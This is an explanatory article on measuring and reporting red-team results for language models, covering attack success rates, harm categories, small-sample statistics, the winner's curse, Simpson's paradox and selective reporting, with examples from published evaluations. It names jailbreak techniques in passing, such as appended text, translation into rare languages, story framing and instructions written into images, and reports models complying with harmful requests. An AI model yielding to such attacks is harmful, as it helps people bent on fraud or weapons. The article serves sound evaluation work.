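# Selective reporting by harm category in red-team results

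## What is a red-team result, and how is it divided?

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it misbehave. Testers send the model requests it should refuse, such as for help with fraud or a weapon, and record its responses. Developers use the findings to fix the model before release, and outsiders read them as evidence of how safe it is.

Red teaming has roots in computer security, where an exercise usually produces a list of the holes that the testers found. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Many studies now also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack succeeded. People use these rates to rank models, to show that a safety fix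 worked, and to argue that one method of attack beats another, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

A large study can produce hundreds of such rates, one for each combination of model, attack and kind of harm, and a summary has no room for all of them. Selective reporting begins when researchers look at the results before choosing which ones to show or emphasize.

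### One request through a test

Suppose a study includes a request for help building a fake bank login page. The model will probably refuse the request if it is sent unchanged, so the tester applies an attack, which rewrites the request or changes the model's settings. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it is meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks add text to the end of the request, some translate it into a language that is rare in the model's training data, and some make it part of a story.

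The model then responds. Its response depends on the input and on settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success and records a 1 or a 0. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for phrases of refusal, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model following written instructions. In an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid workers attacked a model in conversation and rated each of their own attempts from 0 to 4. To calculate a success rate from such ratings, someone must first choose the lowest score that counts as a success.

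The tester repeats all this for n requests, and the simplest success rate is

ASR = (number of requests with a verdict of 1) ÷ n

Studies define the attack success rate differently. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used set of harmful requests with a standard testing procedure, define it as the percentage of test cases that draw out the unwanted behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count a request as a success if any of the permitted responses to it passes the judge, so extra tries can only raise the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading, since most published rates give the fraction of goals that the attacker reached and are a poor guide to the fraction of attacks that worked.

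### How the table grows

Most studies sort their requests into harm categories, such as fraud or child safety, using their own lists. HarmBench has seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

Now take a modest study with 3 models, 4 attacks and 10 harm categories. One combination of model, attack and category is a cell, and there are 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 of them. If each category holds 20 requests and each model answers once per attack, the study collects 2,400 responses. A reporter can show the cells, or can pool them in any of several ways:

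| Rate reported for | Number of rates | Responses behind each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1 | 2,400 |
| Each model | 3 | 800 |
| Each attack | 4 | 600 |
| Each harm category | 10 | 240 |
| Each model and attack | 12 | 200 |
| Each model and category | 30 | 80 |
| Each attack and category | 40 | 60 |
| Each cell | 120 | 20 |

The same responses thus yield 220 different success rates, more than half of which are based on 20 responses each. Attacks also tend to come in several prompt variants, with different wordings, templates or settings. Three variants of each attack would make 360 cells, and a second judge would double that number.

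Real studies easily reach these sizes. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks, plus the unaltered requests, on three small models and scored the responses with three judges. That gave them 81 success rates from only 50 requests, before any division by harm. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks on 33 models; with seven harm categories, the full grid would have 4,158 cells if every attack could run on every model. The data also isn't spread evenly over a grid. Ganguli and colleagues divided 38,961 attempts among three sizes and four types of model, and the twelve groups ranged from 1,151 attempts to 17,739. The largest group was that size because the researchers wanted its conversations as training data, not because they needed a more precise measurement.

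### What a success rate estimates

Strictly, a result such as "30% on fraud" describes particular requests made on a particular day, though readers usually take it as a fact about the model. In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues build the estimand for a jailbreak test from three parts: the range of harmful requests that matter, the conditions under which the attacker works, and the criterion for success. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable.

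Changing any of the three parts can greatly change the number. For the requests, they examined 160 that Chu and colleagues wrote for an earlier study, ten for each of 16 forbidden uses. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models. But complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the high success rate is very weak evidence of danger.

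The conditions cover what the attacker knows, the model's settings and how many tries the rules allow. The criterion for success can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant the absence of familiar refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Much of the gap comes from the different definitions of success, though judges also make plain mistakes.

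Evaluators also choose whether a result describes a model's performance only on the fixed set of questions in a test or across the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST about a technical publication on AI evaluation, draws this distinction. The margin of error is wider for the second measure, because the test contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test but not across the wider universe. Saying that a model is "weak on fraud" is a claim about the wider universe.

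### What one success proves

"This model can be broken here" is an existence claim, so one verified case proves it without statistics. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images, and found that it would produce content that could aid illegal activity when the instructions appeared as writing on an image. One such response, checked by a person, is enough to show that the vulnerability exists. Much red teaming aims only to prove claims of this kind, and one of the team's eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Part of the job of red teaming is to look for kinds of harm that no existing test covers.

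The same case study also claims that the image route was much more vulnerable than the text route, with the model "usually" refusing text requests and "often" complying with image ones. This involves two further kinds of claim. "The model complies with 30% of fraud requests" is a rate claim, and "it complies more often with fraud than with harassment", or "more often than its rival", is a comparative claim. Both need a defined set of requests, a count of failures as well as successes, and some allowance for chance. A collection of successful attacks can't support either, because it doesn't show how many attempts were made.

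A single success also proves the existence claim that a model can fail, but twenty refusals in a row do not disprove it.

### Confidence intervals and p-values

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new attack that succeeds 65% of the time and an older one that succeeds 40% of the time. If each attack were tested on a different set of 20 requests, those rates would correspond to 13 and 8 successes. The gap could be partly due to luck in which requests were chosen for each attack.

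*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation. For a success rate p on n independent requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the rate would typically vary from one sample of requests to the next. For 13 successes in 20 requests, a rate of 65%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that rate, from 44% to 86%.

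That formula is unreliable on small samples, and cells are usually small. If a model refuses all 20 requests in a cell, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as though the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend replacements, including the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives sensible results even when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 0 out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. For the two attacks, it gives 43% to 82% and 22% to 61%. They also advise treating each sub-task of a large test separately, so a cell of 20 responses is still a small sample even if the whole test has 2,400.

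The "95%" describes the method. If someone repeated the study many times with fresh requests, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate, provided the assumptions held. It does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 43% and 82%. People with long training get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

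When two attacks are compared, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including that there is no real difference between the attacks. For 13 against 8 successes out of 20, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives p = 0.20, so two equally good attacks would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in five. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less, and this one falls short. The study is too small to show whether the attacks differ or are equally good. With 200 requests per attack and the same percentages, p would be below 0.001.

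The gaps between models in published rankings are often not statistically significant. When one public comparison of models was re-analysed with *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

One assumption behind a p-value is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Someone who looks through 120 cells and reports the p-value of the most striking one has broken that assumption, so the p-value no longer means what it appears to mean. Confidence intervals have the same weakness.

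### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have been dividing results into subgroups for far longer than AI researchers have. In a clinical trial, they give patients one treatment or another and compare the outcomes. They may then do a subgroup analysis, measuring the effect separately in part of the data, such as patients over 65. A red-team study has much the same structure. The requests correspond to the patients, the attack or the model to the treatment, the judge's verdict to the outcome, and the harm categories to the patient subgroups.

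Red-team tests also resemble clinical trials in how they are planned. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, recommends that researchers define the estimand before the trial by naming the treatments, the population, the variable they will record for each patient and the summary they will compare. All four have counterparts in a red-team test. The guidance also calls randomization and blinding the cornerstones of a controlled trial. Ganguli and colleagues did something close to both when they assigned their workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had.

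But requests differ from patients in ways that affect the statistics, because people write them. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, and several of them then wrote requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. They did not draw those requests from a population, and it is hard to say what the population would be. Miller assumes that the questions in a test come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption makes the formulas work, but no calculation can check it. Trial patients are seldom a random sample either, but they belong to a group that doctors can describe and count, people with a certain disease. There is no register of the harmful requests that a model will one day receive. An interval on hand-written requests is therefore most safely read as showing how much the rate might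 change with another batch written by the same people in the same way.

Some requests also share a template, and the tenth request from a template adds little to the other nine. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score from draw to draw was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten versions of each. Harmful requests built from a template should show the same effect, though its size is unknown. The larger numbers in the table above are also affected, because the 240 responses behind each harm category come from only 20 distinct requests, each used twelve times. Attacks written by people cluster in a similar way, since about 50 of the 324 workers employed by Ganguli and colleagues produced some 80%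 of the attacks.

Red teaming has one advantage over clinical trials: a tester can put an identical request to every model under every attack, whereas a patient who has had one treatment is no longer in the same condition for the next. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each request and then averaging the differences, since a request that is hard for one model is often hard for another. In his worked example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

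Harm categories correspond only loosely to patient subgroups, because researchers choose the categories themselves. Any trial would record a patient's age in the same way, but another team might file the fake bank page under cybercrime instead of fraud. Researchers also decide how many requests each category gets. A hundred of HarmBench's 510 requests ask for copyrighted material, a proportion that reflects how the list was built and not how often people misuse models in that way. If the list had fewer of these requests, the overall success rate could rise or fall without any change in the model.

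## How does dividing the results produce misleading findings?

A model can be equally vulnerable to every kind of harmful request and still show different success rates across categories. Suppose harmful requests have a true success rate of 20% in each of 16 harm categories, and a study tests each category with 10 requests. On average two of the ten will succeed, but by chance some categories will show four successes and others none. Readers may then look for a reason why the model is weak on fraud and strong on weapons, even though it is equally vulnerable to both.

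### The chance of an extreme category

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count. If every request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly x successes in n requests is

P(x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick which x of the n requests succeed. With n = 10 and p = 0.2, this gives:

| Successes out of 10 | Probability for one category | Categories expected among 16 |
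|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 1.4 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.5 |

A category named in advance has only a 3.3% chance of showing a success rate of 50% or more. But the table has 16 categories. Each has a 0.967 probability of staying below 50%, so the probability that all 16 do is 0.967^16, or about 0.59. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one category reaches 50%. By the same calculation, the chance that at least one category shows a rate of zero is 1 − 0.893^16, or 84%.

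In general, if a result has probability a in each cell, the chance of seeing it in at least one of k independent cells is

1 − (1 − a)^k

If the study tests six such models, it has 96 cells, and the chance that at least one cell reaches 50% rises to 96%. About three cells should reach 50%, and about ten should show zero.

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) proves the same formula, with a as the threshold for statistical significance, for a researcher who tests a useless algorithm on many datasets and publishes one result. At the usual threshold of 5%, at least one of 16 results will be "significant" 56% of the time, and at least one of 96 will be more than 99% of the time.

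Cells in real results are not fully independent. The six models usually receive the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, so 96 cells offer fewer than 96 separate chances, and the 96% is somewhat too high. Shared templates have the opposite effect because they make rates near 0% or 100% more common than the binomial distribution predicts.

### Why extreme results shrink on retesting

An observed success rate is the true rate plus some luck, good or bad. The category with the highest rate in a table is likely to be one where luck pushed the number up. When that category is retested, its true rate is the same but the luck is new and averages zero, so the observed rate tends to fall. This is called the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

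In the running example, the highest of the 16 categories shows a success rate of 44% on average, but ten new requests from the same category would average 20%. A category that showed 50% or more the first time has a 3.3% chance of doing so again, the same as any other category. The lowest rates are too low, since a category with no successes would also average 20% on a retest, which would make the model look as if it had become less safe.

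Real differences between categories weaken the curse without removing it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for picking the best-measured of several candidate changes to a model, and it fits categories equally well. Leaving out errors that all the candidates share, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed results, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are categories, about 1.77 for 16 categories. When all the true rates are equal, h² is 0 and σ is 12.6 percentage points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 22 points. The exact binomial answer is 24 points, because the normal curve is only an approximation. If the true rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 12.6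 points, half of the observed variance is real, but the top category's observed rate is still about 16 points above its true rate.

Public rankings of language models provide good evidence of the effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, found the top model on one half, scored it on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The top model's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for the models in second to fifth place. They also estimated how much each full benchmark overstates its top model's score. The two largest estimates, 3.1 and 3.9 points, came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. Even that is enough to matter,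 because seven of the 13 increases in the record score on this benchmark in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

Harm categories often hold 10 or 20 requests, so their highest and lowest rates should be even less reliable. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. In the running example, likewise, with 40 requests per category instead of 10, the highest category would show 32% on average, overstating the true rate by 12 points instead of 24. The chance that any category reached 50% would then be about 1 in 3,000.

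### Two headlines from one table

The results in the table below are invented, but they are typical of a model with a true success rate of 20% in every harm category. They include 32 successes in 160 requests, or 20% overall.

| Successes out of 10 | Categories |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fraud |
| 4 | Harassment |
| 3 | Hacking, privacy, medical advice |
| 2 | Misinformation, hate speech, drugs, copyright, political campaigning |
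| 1 | Self-harm, terrorism, stalking, forged documents |
| 0 | Weapons, child safety |

The attack's creator, who wants it to look powerful, can write that it "succeeds on half of all fraud requests", while the model's developer, who wants the model to look safe, can write that it "resisted every attack involving weapons or child safety". Both statements describe the data correctly, and both will mislead anyone who takes them as facts about the model. Under the assumptions of the example, about a third of all such tables contain at least one category at 50% or more and at least one at zero, which allows claims like these.

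Adding a confidence interval to the headline does not solve the problem, because the interval does not account for the reporter using the results to choose the categories. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 successes out of 10 is 24% to 76%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. A significance test has the same flaw if it compares the two extremes. For example, Fisher's exact test on fraud against weapons gives p = 0.03.

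### Choices after the results are in

Picking the top or bottom row is the simplest way to select. A reporter who has seen the table can also redraw it, and most of the ways of doing so work in either direction:

| Choice | For the attack's author | For the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit categories | 36% on the five highest | 13% on the other eleven |
| Merge categories | 40% on "crimes against individuals" (fraud, harassment, privacy) | 5% on "severe harm" (weapons, child safety, terrorism, self-harm) |
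| Split a category | 80% on phishing, if 4 of 5 such requests within fraud succeeded | 0% on health misinformation, if all 5 such requests failed |
| Rename a category | "Election interference" instead of political campaigning | "Rude messages" instead of harassment |
| Stress one category in the abstract | Fraud | Child safety |

Omitting results can change an average substantially. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) re-examines a published method for choosing which variables a learning algorithm should use. The method's average accuracy over eight datasets was about 84%. Leaving out one weak dataset would have raised that average by up to 3.7 percentage points, or by up to 8.7 if the three weakest were left out.

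Renaming a category is hard to object to because it changes no numbers, but it changes what readers think the numbers measure. A label can be far from the requests behind it, as in the "political activities" category that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, where only one of the ten requests was a clear violation. Stressing one result in the abstract is equally hard to object to, since the full table may be in an appendix, but many people will read only the abstract.

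In a study of several models, the reporter can also raise an attack's average success rate by leaving out a model on which it did poorly. If the attack averages 20% across six models but succeeds only 8% of the time on one of them, dropping that model raises the average to 22.4%. The reporter can usually give a respectable reason, such as that the model is old or that its provider limited the number of requests. Reporters can also test several wordings of a prompt and present the most successful one as the attack.

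The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. The responses came from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 under an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. According to the HarmBench classifier, the attack worked more often on Llama-2 (4.4% against 1.9%). According to OpenAI's moderation tool, it worked more often on Llama-3 (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the second gap was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the researchers labelled all the responses by hand and found little difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Results from six of the eight judges agreed with that finding to within a percentage point.

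The two outlying judges erred mainly on particular kinds of harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 hand-labelled successes, and 14 of those involved misinformation. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human had not counted as successes. A simple search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Changing the judge can therefore raise the number of successes counted in one harm category and lower it in another, even when the model's responses stay the same.

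All these options make k in the formula larger than the number of rows in the table. A reporter can form 65,535 different combinations from 16 categories, including each category alone. Because the combinations overlap, the formula for independent cells doesn't give the exact chance of a striking result, but each extra option can only increase that chance. Readers seldom know how many options there were, which makes it hard to correct for them. Reporters can do all of this in good faith. Someone who merges two categories because they "obviously belong together" may believe it, but might have found them obviously different if the results had been different.

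### The overall rate is also a choice

Reporting only the overall success rate avoids the hunt for extreme categories, but the overall rate depends on how many requests each category contributes. Suppose testers put 100 requests to each of two models, some mild and some severe:

| | Mild requests | Severe requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
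| Model 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Model 2 is worse on both mild and severe requests, but it looks safer because its overall attack success rate is lower. That rate is lower because severe requests succeed less often on both models, and Model 2 received four times as many of them.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests whether language models fall for statistical traps, gives the example of a drug that seems beneficial among all patients together but is harmful within every age group. Unlike the winner's curse, the paradox does not shrink as the sample grows. In the table above, 100 requests per model are too few to show that the models differ at all. With 100,000 requests each and the same mix, chance would hardly matter, but the overall rates would still put the models in the wrong order.

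The reversal can only happen when the models face different mixes of requests. The mixes can differ when human testers choose their own topics, when the two rates come from different studies, or when some responses are missing because a provider's filter blocked them. If every model answers the same complete list of requests, a model that is worse in every category must also be worse overall.

Pooling the results can also mislead, by hiding deterioration. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tests whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such side effect. When the researchers separated the test questions by context, they found significant deterioration in ambiguous situations for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

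### Fixed weights

The remedy for unequal mixes is to calculate a rate for each category and combine the rates with the same weights for every model:

Overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Here r is the success rate in a category, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Model 1 scores (30% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 17.5% and Model 2 scores (40% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 25%. With 80% of the weight on mild requests, the scores are 25% and 34%, and with 80% on severe requests, they are 10% and 16%. Model 2 has the higher success rate in both categories, so it correctly comes out worse with all three weightings, though the gap varies from 6 to 9 percentage points.

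When each of two models does better in a different category, their ranking depends on how the categories are weighted. If Model 3 complies with 20% of mild requests and 15% of severe ones, and Model 1 with 30% and 5%, they tie under equal weights. Model 1 ranks better if severe requests get more than half the weight, and Model 3 ranks better if they get less. A reporter who sets the weights after seeing the rates can therefore choose which model ranks first.

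Such crossings are common in tests of ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 openly available models on questions sorted by subject, and 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science and the art and sports category. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within 5 points, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a typical subject. Safety rankings appear somewhat more stable. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of models' safety, security and privacy, re-ranks its models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. The broad tiers held steady, but the order within each tier depended on the weights. A model may therefore stay in the safest group when the weights change but no longer rank as the safest.

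No set of weights is neutral. Equal weights give a category of copyright requests the same importance as one about weapons, and weights based on severity require somebody to judge how much worse one harm is than another. Chouldechova and colleagues favour no single scheme, but they say that comparing two categories clearly makes sense when the requests in each reflect what users of a deployed system actually ask. The rates then show which kind of misuse succeeds more often in practice. Otherwise, the rates may differ only because the requests in one category are harder.

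Weighting also makes the total score less precise when a small category gets a large weight. With equal weights, the 20 mild requests put to Model 2 count for half of its score, and the standard error of that score is 5.7 points, compared with about 3.5 without reweighting. Balancing the requests when designing the test is better than reweighting them afterwards. Publishing the counts for every category lets readers apply their own weights.

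### Two demonstrations from machine learning

Researchers in another area of machine learning have shown how misleading selective reporting can be, though the results were divided by dataset rather than harm category. The UCR archive is a public collection of time series, such as heart traces and sensor readings, used to test classification algorithms. In 2018 it was growing from 85 datasets to 128, and its maintainers had noticed that many papers reported results on only some of them without explaining why. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) responded to this with a spoof passage from an imaginary paper, in which a new method called FQT beat a standard method on all 20 of the datasets shown. The largest improvement cut the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

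The published numbers were all genuine. FQT (First Quarter Truncation) discards the first quarter of each time series and applies the standard method to the rest. On the full set of 85 datasets, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins. The 20 published datasets included all 19 wins. The losses were generally larger than the gains, and accuracy fell by 23 points on one set of medical images. Dau and colleagues object that outsiders can't tell whether a paper's authors chose their datasets before or after seeing the results, though they accuse no one of cheating. They also reject lack of space as an excuse for leaving out datasets, since one small chart can summarise any number of them.

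FQT had to beat only one rival, but selective reporting can also make a method look like the best of many. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared about 55 language models on a benchmark of eight tasks. Six different models came top across the 70 possible selections of four tasks. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) found that 46% of the forecasting methods tested could each be made to look like the best by choosing four of 13 datasets. Four is a typical number of datasets for papers in that field.

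Komiyama and Maehara showed that reporting only selected datasets can reverse a well-supported finding. They compared two standard algorithms, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 datasets. The trees were better on average, by 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the most common class and 1 means perfect. The researchers then acted as a dishonest reporter who wants logistic regression to win, and picked the five datasets that favoured it most. An ordinary significance test on those five gave p = 0.0026 in favour of logistic regression.

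Requiring more datasets does not prevent selective reporting from misleading readers. Komiyama and Maehara prove that the risk depends on the share of available results that the reporter can leave out. Even someone who must publish nearly half of them can usually make a worthless method look significant, and this becomes easier as the number of available results grows. A report that lists many harm categories can therefore still mislead if the study covered many more.

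Checking afterwards worked better. An inspector draws five datasets at random from the full 66 and tests whether the published five have a suspiciously higher average. In 1,000 trials, this detected the selection 959 times. The inspector needs results that the reporter did not choose, and anyone can produce those when the datasets are public. Outsiders cannot do the same for a red-team study that keeps its requests private.

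## What do published red-team reports do with harm categories?

Readers can only spot selective reporting if a report says enough about its categories. Three recent reports show how much that detail varies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's first language model, Beam, which anyone can download. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1. Many developers publish a document like this with a new model to describe how they tested it. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial models as an outside researcher. All three reports give the share of responses that were safe, so higher numbers are better, and the attack success rate is roughly 100% minus that share.

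| Test | Harm categories | Size of each category | Intervals | Can readers rebuild the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, conversations | 15 | 100 conversations | None | Yes, as a plain average |
| Anthropic, single requests | 16 | Not given | On the overall rate | No |
| Contreras | 10 | 20 to 25 requests | None | Yes, as a plain average |

### Beam's results by category

Reflection AI tested Beam on 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 harm categories, running each conversation three times. Sixty of the 100 were single requests, half of them harmless, to check that the model doesn't refuse too much. The other 40 lasted about three turns and included at least one harmful request. Beam passed if it refused a harmful request or "pivoted" to helping with something else, such as finding support services. It passed 88.9% of the time, the highest rate among the 13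 downloadable models in the comparison.

The report gives a rate for every model in every category, except for one missing cell, so readers can check this headline. Beam's 15 rates do average 88.9%, ranging from 83.3% for biological weapons to 96.0% for adult sexual content.

The full table also shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each category. The runner-up, Muse Glimmer, averages 85.7%, about 3.3 percentage points behind Beam. Half of that gap comes from adult sexual content, where Muse Glimmer scores 71.4%. Muse Glimmer has the higher rate on biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, self-harm, and non-sexual harm to children. Across the three weapons categories (biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear), Muse Glimmer averages 88.1% and Beam 85.8%, so someone who cares mainly about weapons would rank Muse Glimmer above Beam.

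That is only worth doing if the differences between categories are real, and the report gives no confidence intervals for judging whether they are. It also doesn't give the number of harmful requests in each category, though the design implies about 70 to 150. With 100 independent requests, a rate of 89% has a standard error of 3.1 points. The standard deviation of Beam's 15 rates is also 3.1 points, so chance alone could produce about as much variation between categories as the table shows. This comparison is rough because repeating each conversation three times makes the rates more precise, while taking several requests from one conversation makes them less precise.

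A second comparison in the report suggests a similar amount of noise. Reflection AI tested a compressed version of Beam that stores its numbers in 8 bits. It scored 2.7 points higher than the original on copyright and 2.6 higher on hate speech. Compression is unlikely to have made the model safer, and the company says only that it saw no significant loss of safety. Gaps of two or three points between categories, or between models within a category, may also be noise.

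The judge, a language model, also makes errors. On 600 responses that three people had also labelled, it disagreed with the majority label 8.5% of the time, which is not much lower than Beam's 11.1% failure rate on harmful requests.

The report's abstract gives the 88.9% figure but leaves a less favourable result to the body of the report, which is selective emphasis rather than withholding. In that test, a simulated malicious user spent up to 15 turns steering a model that could use software tools towards a harmful act. Beam complied in 14.5% of these trials, and five of the other 12 models complied less often. This result is an average across 11 categories with ten scenarios each, and the report does not break it down by category. Reflection AI left out the weapons and cyberattack categories, explaining that they are hard to simulate realistically and that other tests cover them.

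### Success per attempt and scenarios ever broken

Reflection AI also commissioned Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, to attack Beam with an automated attacker called Shade. Each scenario sets one specific harmful goal, and Shade makes up to 200 attempts to reach it. The report defines two measures:

Attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Break rate = scenarios with at least one successful attempt ÷ all scenarios

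The attack success rate and the break rate can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of breaking a scenario within 200 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^200. An attack success rate of 0.1% then gives a break rate of 18%, 0.5% gives 63%, and 1% gives 87%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because Shade's attempts follow a search and some scenarios are harder than others, so the attempts are not really independent.

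Attempts to break Beam seldom succeeded in any domain, but Shade still found a way through most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and instructions hidden in documents. It broke fewer than half of the scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, where Reflection AI says Beam held up "strongly". The company publishes both the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) and the break rate (the share of scenarios broken at least once), and explains the difference. A report that gave only one of these rates could call Beam robust in every domain or breakable in most of them, depending on which it chose. The break rate is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could do, but it means little without the number of attempts.

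The domains are also small, with 100 scenarios on cyberattacks and 50 each on biological weapons, chemical weapons and other harmful content. The last group includes 40 scenarios of general misuse, about three for each of 13 kinds of harm, such as arson and defamation. So few scenarios could show that Beam can fail on arson, but not how often it does.

Even the number of scenarios is unclear for some categories. The report states that there are 50 on biological weapons, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 tasks, and the same is true of chemical weapons. The number affects how much can be inferred from "fewer than half". If Shade broke 40% of the scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval would be 28% to 54% with 50 scenarios and 33% to 48% with 150, so only the first interval would include 50%.

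### Changing categories at Anthropic

Anthropic tests its models on single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The system card gives one overall rate per model, with a margin of error, but no table for the 16 areas. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of requests (± 0.73 points) when developers' software connected to it directly, without standing instructions (a "system prompt"), compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate, at 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5.

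The text attributes most of Fable 5.1's 1.67-point shortfall against Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence. A small overall gap can hide a much larger one in a single area. If the 16 areas have equal weight, a one-point fall in one area lowers the overall rate by only a sixteenth of a point. The rate for illegal substances must then have been at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's to account for more than half of the gap (1.67 ÷ 2 × 16 = 13.4).

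Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then offer related practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but they counted as failures under the deliberately strict grading.

For longer conversations, the card has charts by risk area. Each area has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across areas, so the charts can't be used to identify the model's "weakest" category. Child safety has its own tables with margins of error. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of child safety conversations (± 6 points), compared with 89% (± 5) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic correctly describes this difference as within the margin of error, but the test is also too small to rule out a real decline of several points.

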